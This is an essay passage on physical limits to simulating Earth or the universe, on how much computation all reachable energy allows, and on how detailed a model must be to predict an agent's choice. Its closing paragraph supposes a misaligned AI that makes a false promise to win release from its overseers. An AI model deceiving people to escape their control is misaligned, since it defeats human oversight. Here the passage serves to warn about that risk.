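The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, and the first simulation would need about 3 × 10³⁰ times that much, so Vazza calls it physically impossible. Encoding the Earth would take roughly as much energy as a globular cluster of several hundred thousand stars would release if all of them were turned into radiation. He expects every time step to take about as much again, and calls simulating the Earth this way practically impossible.

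For the third case, he looked for the coarsest Earth that would still agree with experiments. The Large Hadron Collider probes distances of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, but only inside its own ring, and a simulator could use a fine grid there and a coarse one elsewhere. Cosmic rays probe smaller distances still, but only in the last hundred kilometres or so of air above the ground. High-energy neutrinos cross the entire planet. The most energetic one detected so far had about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of

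λ = hc/E ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres.

Vazza takes this length, λ, as the largest cell size the grid can have, and scales down the Earth's information by the ratio of the Planck length squared to λ squared. This is generous to the simulator, because storing even one bit for every cell in the Earth's volume would take more bits, about 6 × 10⁸⁹.

Encoding the low-resolution Earth once takes only as much energy as the sun gives off in two minutes, which Vazza thinks an advanced civilisation might manage. Running it is much harder. A time step can't be longer than light takes to cross one cell, 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps, and every step updates every bit. Vazza considers running the simulation on a black hole just large enough to hold the data, which would have the mass of an asteroid and a radius of about a nanometre. Depending on its temperature, it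 could update each bit between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ times a second. One simulated second would then take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza prints 14 million for the lower figure, but his 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds are 1.3 million years.) He calculates that the computer would need at least 10⁶⁶ watts to keep up with real time, which would mean converting far more than all the stars in the visible universe into energy.

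If the simulator could somehow use much longer steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, simulating one second would take at most about three hours. Vazza chose that step length because it is about the shortest interval anyone has measured in a laboratory.

He also drew a million random sets of physical constants and found some that would make a low-resolution simulation of Earth feasible, but they differ from ours by orders of magnitude. He concludes that no future technology could simulate this universe from within a universe with the same physics.

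### Generating only what people observe

Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in a commentary with the same title as his paper, and they explain their case for general readers in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They accept that Vazza's three conclusions are probably correct, but they don't think Bostrom's argument depends on any of the simulations Vazza tested. Bostrom said in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was "obviously infeasible". His argument requires only that the simulated people have convincing and consistent experiences.

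Bostrom (2025) also says in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that Vazza misses the point. He adds that even if complete simulations were possible, simulators could run a far larger number of simplified ones with the same resources, so a simulated person would probably be in a simplified one.

In the conclusion of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza grants that simulating a single brain, with everything else a detailed hallucination, faces no obvious computational limit. But he thinks that many brains would need a shared and consistent world, and that once they start doing physical experiments, this "quickly escalates" into a model of the whole Earth down to very small scales. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this escalation without arguing for it, even though it is the point in dispute. They think the world has to be consistent only where somebody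 checks it.

A simulator could produce the evidence for the neutrinos that set the resolution of Vazza's grid without using a grid. People know of these neutrinos only from records of light in a detector, and the simulator could write those records directly, without following anything through 12,700 kilometres of rock. The invented neutrinos would need believable energies and directions, and any that seemed to come from a particular galaxy would have to fit what telescopes show there. The simulator would therefore have to keep track of what it had already shown people.

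Storing only what people experience could take little memory. Bostrom's figures imply about 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human experience so far. At 10⁸ bits per second, a record of everything anyone has ever seen, heard or felt would take 1.5 × 10²⁸ bits. At one bit per atomic nucleus, that would fit in about 1.5 tonnes of matter. Vazza's low-resolution Earth needs about 10²³ times as many bits.

The computation needed to invent new details that fit the old ones is much harder to estimate. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI doing this with direct access to the simulated brains, so that it could predict a shift of attention and prepare the scene in time. He doesn't estimate how much computation the AI itself would need. Edge and Brown cite research estimating that people use about 10 bits of information per second, far less than their senses take in. Producing a convincing scene could still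 take a lot of computation, because those 10 bits could come from anywhere in it.

Edge and Brown have the better argument about escalation. The computation has to grow with the number of observations that people make and compare, and with the calculations they check. Vazza's paper does not show that it also has to grow with the amount of unobserved rock. Vazza (2026) replied on social media that he stands by his result. He says he tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and could find no way to test a version in which only one mind exists. That is a fair defence of his calculations, but not of his full title, which calls it "(nearly) impossible that we live in a simulation".

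### Running the simulation slowly

A simulation doesn't have to run as fast as the world outside. If a simulated second takes a million years, the clocks and thoughts inside slow down together, so nobody inside can tell. Vazza rejects his third case mainly for being too slow, but by his own figures, the black hole would last at least 10³⁵ seconds before evaporating. Even at 100 million years per simulated second, that is long enough to simulate about a trillion years on Earth. This assumes that black holes can compute reliably, which Reilly and Lloyd now doubt.

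Running slowly doesn't reduce the number of steps, though. If the computer erases all its data at every step and releases the heat at 2.7 kelvins, each simulated second takes

4.3 × 10²⁸ J × 2.4 × 10³¹ ≈ 10⁶⁰ joules,

which is more than four times the energy in the entire mass of the Milky Way. All the energy in the visible universe would run out after about 8,000 simulated years.

A reversible computer could avoid most of this. Vazza says in a footnote that some erasure is unavoidable, both for operations such as AND and for correcting errors. He is wrong about AND, which a Toffoli gate can compute without erasing anything, but right about errors. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, replies that correcting errors may take considerably less energy in a reversible computer. It would have to take extremely little, because the low-resolution Earth needs about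 4 × 10⁸² bit updates per simulated second. If one update in 10¹⁵ went wrong, removing the errors from each simulated second would still take at least 10⁴⁵ joules, about 80 billion years of the sun's output.

### Which of Vazza's cases survive?

Vazza's figures for encoding energy are less reliable than they look, because the Landauer bound doesn't apply to writing known data on blank memory, and the Bekenstein bound may far exceed the information needed to describe the actual Earth. Vazza accepts that coarser descriptions can be much shorter, and has estimated that the statistical evolution of the largest structures in the visible universe fits in fewer than 10¹⁸ bits. But he thinks an error-free simulation at every scale would need vastly more.

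These objections don't refute his first case. A computer that stored 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits would itself have to obey the Bekenstein bound, so it would need as much energy and space as the whole visible universe. Running it slowly wouldn't help, because it would still have to store the same number of bits.

The Earth at full detail would fit in a much smaller computer. Vazza calculates that a black hole with about a third of the sun's mass could hold the data. But if each step lasts as long as light takes to cross a Planck length, simulating one second takes about 2 × 10¹¹⁸ operations. By Lloyd's method, a computer using all the energy in the visible universe could perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁰⁵ operations per second. It would need hundreds of thousands of years to simulate that one second, so it is fair of Vazza to call the simulation "practically impossible."

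The low-resolution Earth is also out of reach in practice, more because of the energy it needs than because of its slowness. But a coarser Earth is possible, because Edge and Brown are right that the simulator doesn't have to use the same fine grid throughout the planet.

### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that no computer could simulate the universe, even with unlimited energy. They begin with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and is one that a computer program can list, some true statements do not follow from it. They expect any computable theory of quantum gravity to be based on such axioms, so it would leave some physical facts unprovable. They also cite questions in physics that no algorithm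 can answer in general, such as whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up. They therefore propose that nature includes a non-algorithmic layer that settles these facts. A simulation is an algorithm and would lack that layer, so they conclude that the universe can't be a simulation.

*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) uses the Game of Life to argue that a system can be simulated even if some questions about it are undecidable. In the game, each square of a grid is either alive or dead. A live square survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet any computer can run the game, because finding the next step only requires counting neighbours. Undecidability would prevent a simulation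 only if getting from one moment to the next in nature required solving an undecidable problem, and Redden points out that nobody has found a physical process that requires this.

Redden's reply to Faizal and colleagues succeeds because they reach their conclusion by assuming that physics contains something no algorithm can reproduce, which is the point in dispute. Even if they were right about the universe as a whole, a simulator that generates only what people observe would not have to reproduce every physical truth.

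### The worlds that physics excludes

Physical limits prevent any computer inside the visible universe from simulating it in full detail. In practice, they also rule out simulating a whole planet on a uniform grid as fine as Vazza's. They don't rule out simulating only what a world's inhabitants observe, which might take little more computation than simulating their brains if consistent details are computationally easy to invent.

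The wilderness-lovers want such a world to show them what the real music-lovers will choose. Bostrom's simulators, by contrast, only have to keep people from noticing anything odd, and the philosopher David Chalmers says his own arguments about simulation require only humanlike simulations, which show a way a human being might have been. The wilderness-lovers could rewind after a mistake, but if they edited a simulated music-lover's memories to hide it, they might change the decision they were trying to predict.

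On the other hand, the wilderness-lovers may need very little of the music-lovers' world. If a music-lover's senses take in as much as a human's, an hour of deliberation needs at most 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits of input, or about 45 gigabytes. The wilderness-lovers could easily store that much, but would have to guess what a music-lover sees and hears.

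## How many minds could all the available matter and energy run?

A civilisation that wanted to run as many minds as it could would probably start with its own star. The sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If a swarm of collectors caught all of that, and the civilisation spent it on erasing bits at 300 kelvins, it could erase

3.8 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second.

No engine can turn all the sunlight into useful work, but the loss is small. In *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, Scharf and Witkowski (2023) put the usable share at 90 to 95% for surroundings between 375 and 275 kelvins.

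The number of minds depends on how many bits each one erases per second. If each operation erases one bit, 10¹⁵ erasures per second are enough for a model of groups of neurons, and the sun could power 1.3 × 10³² such minds. A model that tracks where protein complexes are in each cell would need 10³⁰ erasures per second, and the sun could power 1.3 × 10¹⁷ of those, or about 16 million for every person now alive. If each operation erases 10,000 bits instead, the number of these more detailed minds falls to about 1,600 per person.

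Energy limits the number of minds long before matter does. At one bit per atomic nucleus, the memory for one of the more detailed minds would weigh less than a gram, and the memory for all 1.3 × 10¹⁷ of these minds would weigh less than Halley's comet.

### Why a colder computer needs a bigger radiator

At 30 kelvins, an erasure takes a tenth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvins, so the same star could power ten times as many erasures. But the computers would still have to radiate 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Each square metre of surface radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so a surface at a tenth of the temperature needs 10,000 times the area.

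| Temperature | Bits erased per second | Radius of a sphere that radiates the sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the sun |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 170 times the Earth's distance |
| 3 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ | nearly half a light-year |

If a civilisation spread the whole mass of the Earth over the 30-kelvin sphere, each square metre would get less than a gram. The 3-kelvin sphere has to be larger still because it also absorbs background radiation at 2.7 kelvins.

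A civilisation could instead keep the same radiator and use its energy more slowly. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) show in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the total number of erasures from a fixed store of energy then rises as the fourth root of the time taken to use it. Using the store 10,000 times more slowly therefore allows ten times as many erasures. This relationship holds until the radiator is nearly as cold as the sky around it.

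### Lloyd's estimate for the observable universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd extended his laptop calculation to everything close enough for light to have reached us since the Big Bang. He ignored factors as small as 2π, so by the Margolus–Levitin bound, matter with energy E performs about E/ħ operations per second. If the universe has age t and density ρ, the visible part has a volume of about (ct)³ and an energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Over the whole of that time, the matter could have performed

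ρc²(ct)³ × t/ħ = ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰ operations.

The formula simplifies because the universe is close to its critical density, at which galaxies move apart just fast enough never to fall back together. That density is about 1/Gt², and putting it into the formula gives (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

To estimate the memory, Lloyd treated all the matter as radiation, as he had with the laptop, and got about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can also store information, the limit rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, but he cautions that a firm figure needs a quantum theory of gravity.

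These numbers are an upper limit on what any computer could have done so far, even one built from all the visible matter. They are also a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the visible universe directly. Lloyd considers both readings uncontroversial. He is more tentative about a third, in which the universe is itself a computer that has performed 10¹²⁰ operations. Most of these operations would be particles moving and interacting, so the universe would mainly be computing its own evolution. All three readings depend on counting operations by energy, which Jordan showed is not the only way to count them.

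Later authors often give 10¹²² instead. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* attributes to Lloyd a maximum that grows as the square of time and is now 10¹²² bits for the region we can have had contact with. The difference matters little, because (t/t_P)² is about 6 × 10¹²¹ for an age of 13.8 billion years. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* cites a separate argument by the physicist Raphael Bousso that the accelerating expansion of space limits any single experiment to about 10¹²² bits, however long it lasts. In a crude model, an ordinary computer could search only about 10⁶¹ bits before most of the others had receded out of reach.

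In principle, 10¹²⁰ operations could simulate about 3 × 10⁸⁰ hundred-year lives, if each takes 10³⁰ operations per second. But *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) calculates that blind guessing with that many operations is guaranteed to succeed only if the thing sought has a description of no more than about 400 bits.

### What the expansion of space puts out of reach

Lloyd's figures concern the past. How much a civilisation can compute from now on depends on how much matter it can still reach, and that amount is shrinking because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation for the acceleration is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space expands. If that is right, distances will eventually grow exponentially at a fixed rate H, and anything farther away than c/H will recede faster than light. Krauss and Starkman,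 in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, put this distance at about 18 billion light-years and calculate that in a little over two trillion years, nothing outside our own supercluster will be detectable.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman also calculate how much energy a civilisation could collect in one place. They imagine machines that spread out at almost the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Beams sent from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, so the machines can use only an eighth of the volume inside it. The expansion of the universe also stretches the returning light, which reduces its energy to an eighth on average. The civilisation therefore receives 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

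Colonies that use matter where they find it can do better. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 2.3 × 10⁵² kilograms of matter, equivalent to about 2 × 10⁶⁹ joules. About 85% of this mass is dark matter, which might serve as fuel but probably not as computers. Less than 1% is stars. The colonies would eventually lose contact with one another, but this wouldn't be a problem if each ran separate minds.

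A cosmological constant also sets a lowest temperature. The horizon gives off a faint radiation, as a black hole does, at

T = ħH/2πk ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins,

and nothing can stay colder than this without a refrigerator. Krauss and Starkman divide their 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules by the Landauer bound at that temperature and get 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. They note that this is close to Lloyd's number, but the two count different things. Lloyd counted steps that matter could already have taken, which need not release any heat. Krauss and Starkman counted future erasures at the lowest possible temperature. At today's 2.7 kelvins, the same energy would erase only about 10⁹⁰ bits. Even with their larger figure, they calculate, computing power could not go on doubling at its historical rate for more than 600 years.

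### Dyson's hope of endless thought

In 1979, before anyone knew that the universe's expansion was accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could think forever on a finite store of energy. Freese and Kinney set out his reasoning in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. A creature at temperature T thinks at a rate proportional to T, and each thought takes energy proportional to T, so its power use is proportional to T². If it lets its temperature fall in inverse proportion to time, its total number of thoughts grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit, while its total energy use grows like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65.

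Dyson saw that the creature would overheat, because the fastest rate at which it can radiate heat falls as T³. He proposed that it hibernate, staying awake for a share of the time proportional to T and radiating heat even while asleep. Its average power then also falls as T³, and its rate of thinking falls as T². If the temperature falls as 1/√t, the creature can still have infinitely many thoughts using finite energy.

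This plan fails if there is a cosmological constant. The temperature then can't fall below 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, so every thought takes at least a fixed amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), citing Dyson, also reports that his scheme fails if the accelerated expansion continues. Krauss and Starkman argued that endless thought is impossible in any expanding universe. A creature that hibernates needs an alarm clock to wake it, and every alarm clock eventually fails. A creature with a finite memory also has to erase old memories to make room for new ones.

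Freese and Kinney dispute that more general claim. If the energy driving the acceleration thins out as space expands, the horizon cools too, and in many such universes it cools fast enough for Dyson's scheme to work. But they accept that a finite creature can store only a finite number of memories. I think this limit matters more for counting minds than the dispute about endless thought, because a machine with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself. Even if it ran forever, it could run only a finite number of different minds.

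### Should a civilisation wait for a colder universe?

The background radiation will cool to the horizon temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule released into it will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather matter early, before the expansion carries it away, and then stay dormant until the radiation has cooled. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of some animals in hot summers, and propose it as a reason nobody has seen aliens. By their figures, the mass of the Earth could power more computation in the cold era than the observable universe could now.

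Their calculations show how hard it would be to achieve the full 10³⁰. Computing produces heat, so a civilisation that filled a supercluster 160 million light-years in radius and used a single watt in total would settle at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvins, about 10¹⁹ times the minimum temperature. Near the minimum, it would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to leave. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvins, memory errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent.

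Sandberg and colleagues therefore treat 10⁻⁸ kelvins as more realistic. That is a gain of about 3 × 10⁸ over today's background, and it would let a supercluster's ordinary matter pay for 10⁹³ erasures. Using up the same matter within 10³³ years, in case protons decay, would mean running warmer and would give about 2.5 × 10⁹⁰. (They print 10⁸⁰, but their power, duration and temperature give the higher number.)

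Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait. The entropy removed from a memory can go into anything that has less than the maximum entropy for its energy, whereas Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues use "negentropy" for the difference between that maximum and the actual entropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any temperature.

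For example, a civilisation with one hot rock and one cold rock can run a heat engine between them to power bit erasures, putting the entropy into the cold rock, until both reach the same temperature. With an ideal engine, the number of bits erased depends only on how far the rocks' total entropy can rise, so it is the same now as in a trillion years. The energy stays in the rocks as heat, and the civilisation can release it later into a colder sky.

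The universe today is full of such differences, since it contains hot stars, cold dust and unburnt hydrogen. Waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and let everything settle to one temperature, and Bennett and colleagues agree that it helps then. If the background cools a little and the civilisation exploits the difference immediately, the number of erasures it gets is proportional to the square of the difference. Halving the size of each step therefore doubles the number of steps but quarters the yield from each, which halves the total. A civilisation that uses every tiny difference as it appears gets almost no erasures, while one that waits for a single large drop gets a number inversely proportional to the final temperature.

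Sandberg and colleagues are right that a civilisation that radiates its waste heat into space, as the computers around the sun would, could have erased more bits by using the same energy later. But a careful civilisation can compute now without giving up that later gain, as Bennett and colleagues point out, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. They also doubt that the gain would survive a realistic model, since insulation is never perfect and heat passes very slowly into the thin radiation left by then.

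If a civilisation built a computer now instead of waiting, the computer would exchange heat with radiation at 2.7 kelvins, rather than at the horizon's temperature. Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, calculates the minimum heat of erasure at the horizon's temperature throughout cosmic history. He finds that this minimum falls as space expands and becomes constant under a cosmological constant, but he warns against treating the horizon as a heat bath.

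### Which assumption changes the count most?

Sandberg and colleagues estimate how much matter a civilisation could reach. If it turned all that matter into energy and used the energy to erase bits at 300 kelvins, it could erase about 7 × 10⁸⁹ of them. At 10³⁰ erasures per second, that would give 2 × 10⁵² years of experience, far more than anyone would need to emulate a few strangers. The table compares how much each assumption could change this estimate.

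| Assumption | Range | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Detail of the brain model | groups of neurons to single molecules | 10²⁸ |
| Energy available | the sun's lifetime output to all reachable matter | 10²⁵ |
| Reversible computing in one planetary system | an erasure at every operation to almost none | up to 10²⁰ |
| Temperature of the surroundings | 2.7 K to 10⁻⁸ K | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Temperature of the surroundings | 2.7 K to the horizon's minimum | 10³⁰ |

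The figure for reversible computing assumes that all of the planets' mass computes at 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram and makes far fewer than one error per 10²⁰ operations.

The most important assumption is how detailed the brain model must be. With one erasure per operation at 300 kelvins, a single star can run between about 13,000 and 10³² minds, depending on that detail. Temperature has a larger effect in theory, but the factor of 10³⁰ requires a wait of more than a trillion years and computers that hardly ever perform an operation. At 10⁻⁸ kelvins, the factor falls to 3 × 10⁸.

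## How detailed must a model be to predict another agent's choice?

The wilderness-lovers need to know only whether the music-lovers will leave a planet wild, not everything a music-lover will do. They can tolerate being wrong some of the time. Under evidential reasoning, how much error they can tolerate depends only on the payoffs.

### How accurate does a prediction have to be?

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability *p*, whichever choice a person makes. Taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000 × *p* on average. Taking both yields $1,000 plus $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). One box is therefore better if

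1,000,000*p* > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* > 0.5005. A predictor that is right just over 50.05% of the time is good enough.

The prisoner's dilemma requires a more accurate prediction. With prizes of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating yields 3*p* on average and defecting yields *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better if 7*p* > 5, which means *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71.4%.

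The same calculation works for planets. If a civilisation values the planet it gives up at *c* and the one it hopes to receive at *b*, cooperating yields *pb* − *c* and defecting yields (1 − *p*)*b*. Cooperating is better if

*p* > ½ + *c*/2*b*.

A prediction accuracy of 55% is enough if the planet received is worth ten times the planet given up, but the prediction has to be almost perfect if the planet received is worth only slightly more.

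These thresholds apply only to a predictor that is equally accurate about both choices. Of Hofstadter's 20 friends, 14 defected and 6 cooperated, so guessing "defect" for every friend would have been right 70% of the time. But that guess would be the same whatever a friend chose, so it would give nobody a reason to cooperate. Let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates if I do, and *r* the probability that it cooperates if I defect. Cooperating is better only if 3*q* > 1 + 4*r*, which is impossible when *q* and *r* are equal. A coarse model therefore has to capture what makes one agent cooperate and another defect, because a good estimate of how many cooperate isn't enough.

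A prediction needs to contain very little information. If both choices are equally likely beforehand, a prediction that is right 5/7 of the time supplies about 0.14 bits, and one that is right 50.05% of the time supplies less than a millionth of a bit. By comparison, the starting state of a brain emulation that tracks ions takes about 10¹⁶ bytes to store. This gap suggests that a model could leave out nearly everything about a person and still be useful.

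A small answer can require a long calculation, so the simplicity of a choice doesn't prove that a simple model can predict it. It takes only one bit to say whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even, but nobody knows how to find that bit, or even guess it with 71% accuracy, without a huge amount of arithmetic. The question is whether predicting a choice also requires a long calculation.

### Irreducible processes

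A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many natural processes are irreducible. If human deliberation is one of them, a reliable predictor has to go through nearly the whole deliberation.

A shortcut is hard to define exactly, partly because the number of steps a task takes depends on the type of machine. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) gives the example of checking whether a string of *l* letters reads the same backwards. A simple computer with one memory tape needs about *l*² steps, while one with two tapes needs about *l*. Extra tapes never reduce the number of steps below about the square root of the one-tape figure.

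Proving that a process is irreducible is harder still. A standard candidate is rule 110, a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and Israeli and Goldenfeld treat it as irreducible for that reason in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) uses a stricter definition and reports that a rigorous proof is still missing. Since the question is open even for a system this simple, nobody can assert that brains are irreducible.

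Even an irreducible process may be predictable in outline. For each of the 256 rules of this type, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to replace groups of cells with single larger cells that follow a rule of their own, and they succeeded for 240. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each group of three cells counts as 1 when all three are 1, and as 0 otherwise, the groups follow a very simple rule in which a group stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Someone who wants to know only about long runs of 1s can use this simpler rule and ignore the other details.

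This is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Prediction* (2010) cites the work as showing that rule 110 becomes relatively simple when coarse-grained. The simple versions presumably include one that tracks only whether a group of five cells reads 01010, a pattern that rule 110 never produces after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld call that result trivial. Their more instructive example is a system in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow an easy rule, so predicting the whole system is as hard as predicting rule 110, but the digits alone can be predicted quickly. A decision to give up a planet might depend on the equivalent of the letters or only on the digits, and we can't tell which from the fact that the whole mind is irreducible.

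Undecidability does not rule out predicting a choice that has a deadline. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) presents a theorem that, for any agent that is autonomous under its definition, no algorithm can answer every question about whether the agent and its surroundings will *ever* reach a given state. But when the choice must be made by a set time, anyone with a full description can run the process up to that time and look, as with the Game of Life.

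Irreducibility may apply to single choices as well as long histories. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that one can ask whether a single machine with one fixed input has a shortcut, a question the usual classes of computational difficulty don't cover. But for any one choice, a trivially fast program that prints either "cooperate" or "defect" will give the right output, so the hard part is knowing which program to use.

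Computational sourcehood is a stronger idea than irreducibility and would matter more here. According to *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), Krumm and Mueller define it roughly as the property that reproducing a process's behaviour requires representing the process itself, with its structure intact. If a particular choice had this property, any successful predictor would contain something like the chooser. But a mind's behaviour as a whole could have the property while many of its individual choices remained easy to predict.

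### The time hierarchy theorem

Unlike irreducibility, the time hierarchy theorem is a proven result. It guarantees that some computations have no large shortcut. The idea is to build a program that defeats every fast predictor. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program M, runs M on that text for up to a million steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Now suppose M is meant to predict D and always finishes within a million steps. Given M's own text, D runs M to the end and contradicts it, so M is wrong about that case. No program that fast can be right about D every time, although D itself takes only somewhat longer than a million steps. (In the full theorem, the number of steps grows with the length of the input.)

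Seth Lloyd applied this kind of reasoning to decision makers, and *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* notes that he offered it as an explanation of why people have the *impression* of free will. Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, observes that the theorem does not rule out a predictor with slightly more computing power than the agent. A civilisation that can use a star's energy output has far more. The theorem also allows for a fast program that is occasionally wrong about D, and a predictor with 71% accuracy is wrong 29% of the time.

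### Chaos and unclonable states

In a chaotic system, small errors keep doubling. If an error ε doubles every *T* seconds, it grows to ε × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* seconds, so each extra bit of precision in the starting measurement extends the forecast by only *T* seconds. This rules out predicting a whole life in detail. If errors in a model of a brain doubled every tenth of a second, a one-minute forecast would use up 600 bits of precision.

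But a chaotic system can have very steady large-scale behaviour. *Prediction* gives the example of an office room with about 10²⁵ molecules, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions while the room's temperature remains predictable. Similarly, a person who knows that seven eights are 56 will give that answer every time, although their neurons are never in the same state twice. A line of reasoning that reliably reaches the same conclusion must be insensitive to most of the underlying noise. Chaos makes it hard to predict choices that are almost evenly balanced, and to predict which memories and moods a person will bring to a decision.

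Aaronson considers a deeper source of unpredictability. If a person's choices depended on the exact quantum states of particles in the brain, nobody could duplicate the person well enough to predict those choices with certainty, because no machine can copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). To see why, suppose a machine correctly copies a quantum bit that is 0 and one that is 1. Because quantum mechanics is linear, if the machine is given a superposition of the two, it outputs a superposition of "both are 0" and "both are 1", which is a pair of linked bits rather than two independent copies.

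Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't matter much in Newcomb's problem. Aaronson says in a comment on his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that the predictor needs only the probability of each choice, though he adds that learning the brain's state might violate the no-cloning theorem. His 2013 essay therefore speculates that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", might go back to the beginning of the universe without ever having been measured. Nobody could assign even probabilities to what they would do. If chaotic processes in the brain amplified a freebit until it changed whether a neuron fired, the resulting behaviour would be unpredictable in principle.

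How much this matters to a single choice depends on how long the amplification takes and how often it affects the decision. If it takes hours, it can affect a choice made in a minute only if it had already started. If it is fast but affects the decision in a share *u* of cases, a predictor that gets all the other cases right is still right at least 1 − *u* of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is enough if *u* is below 2/7. Aaronson grants that people are partly predictable, and discusses success rates of about 60% and 70% at predicting which of two buttons a person will press. Either rate would be enough for Newcomb's problem if it held for both choices. Even 70% is slightly too low for the prisoner's dilemma, but pressing a button for no reason is a poor guide to choices that people think about.

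The no-cloning theorem also adds little to the difficulties of the wilderness-lovers, who can't scan a music-lover in any case.

### Arbitrary details and reasoned decisions

Some logical decision theorists argue that predicting a decision can be far easier than predicting the agent who makes it. Suppose a music-loving agent hums while deciding what to do about the planet. The tune may depend on its childhood, its mood and what it heard that morning, so predicting the tune could take a model of nearly everything in its mind. The decision may depend on much less. If the agent ignores the details, recognises the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with a similar reasoner and works out which choice yields more, a predictor has to get only that reasoning right. Two agents with nothing else in common could reason the same way and reach the same answer.

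Aaronson takes nearly the opposite view of Newcomb's problem. He suggests that predicting whether someone will take one box may be "you-complete", meaning as hard as predicting anything else about that person, because the person could base the choice on an obscure memory. To handle such cases, a predictor would need a model so good that it amounted to another instance of the person.

Both views can be right about different agents. Anyone can tie a decision to an obscure memory, but an agent that hopes to gain from others' predictions has a reason not to. Each arbitrary influence makes it harder to predict, so others are less likely to cooperate with it. A coarse model works well for an agent that has settled on a decision theory and applies it without consulting the rest of its mind. It would have worked poorly for Hofstadter's friends, who reasoned their way to different answers. Predicting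 someone who wavers over such a problem takes a more detailed model, because much more of their personality affects the choice.

An agent's randomness can be separate from its reasoning. Aaronson discusses the objection that an AI could become unpredictable just by taking input from a gerbil in a box. An observer could understand that AI's reasoning completely without being able to predict the gerbil. Aaronson doubts that brains divide so neatly into a reasoning part and a noisy part.

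### Sincere agents and impostors

The argument that prediction takes little computation assumes that agents are what they appear to be. The logical decision theorists who emphasise how simple a decision can be also warn against relying on appearances, usually with a misaligned AI in mind. Suppose the AI promises people half the universe if they release it. They inspect it and don't understand much of what they find, but it looks like the kind of agent that keeps its promises, so they put the chance that it will at 50%. A 50% chance of half the universe seems better than nothing, so they release it. But they would also have released an AI that looked the same and meant to keep everything. Their decision doesn't depend on what the AI will do later, so the AI loses nothing by cheating.

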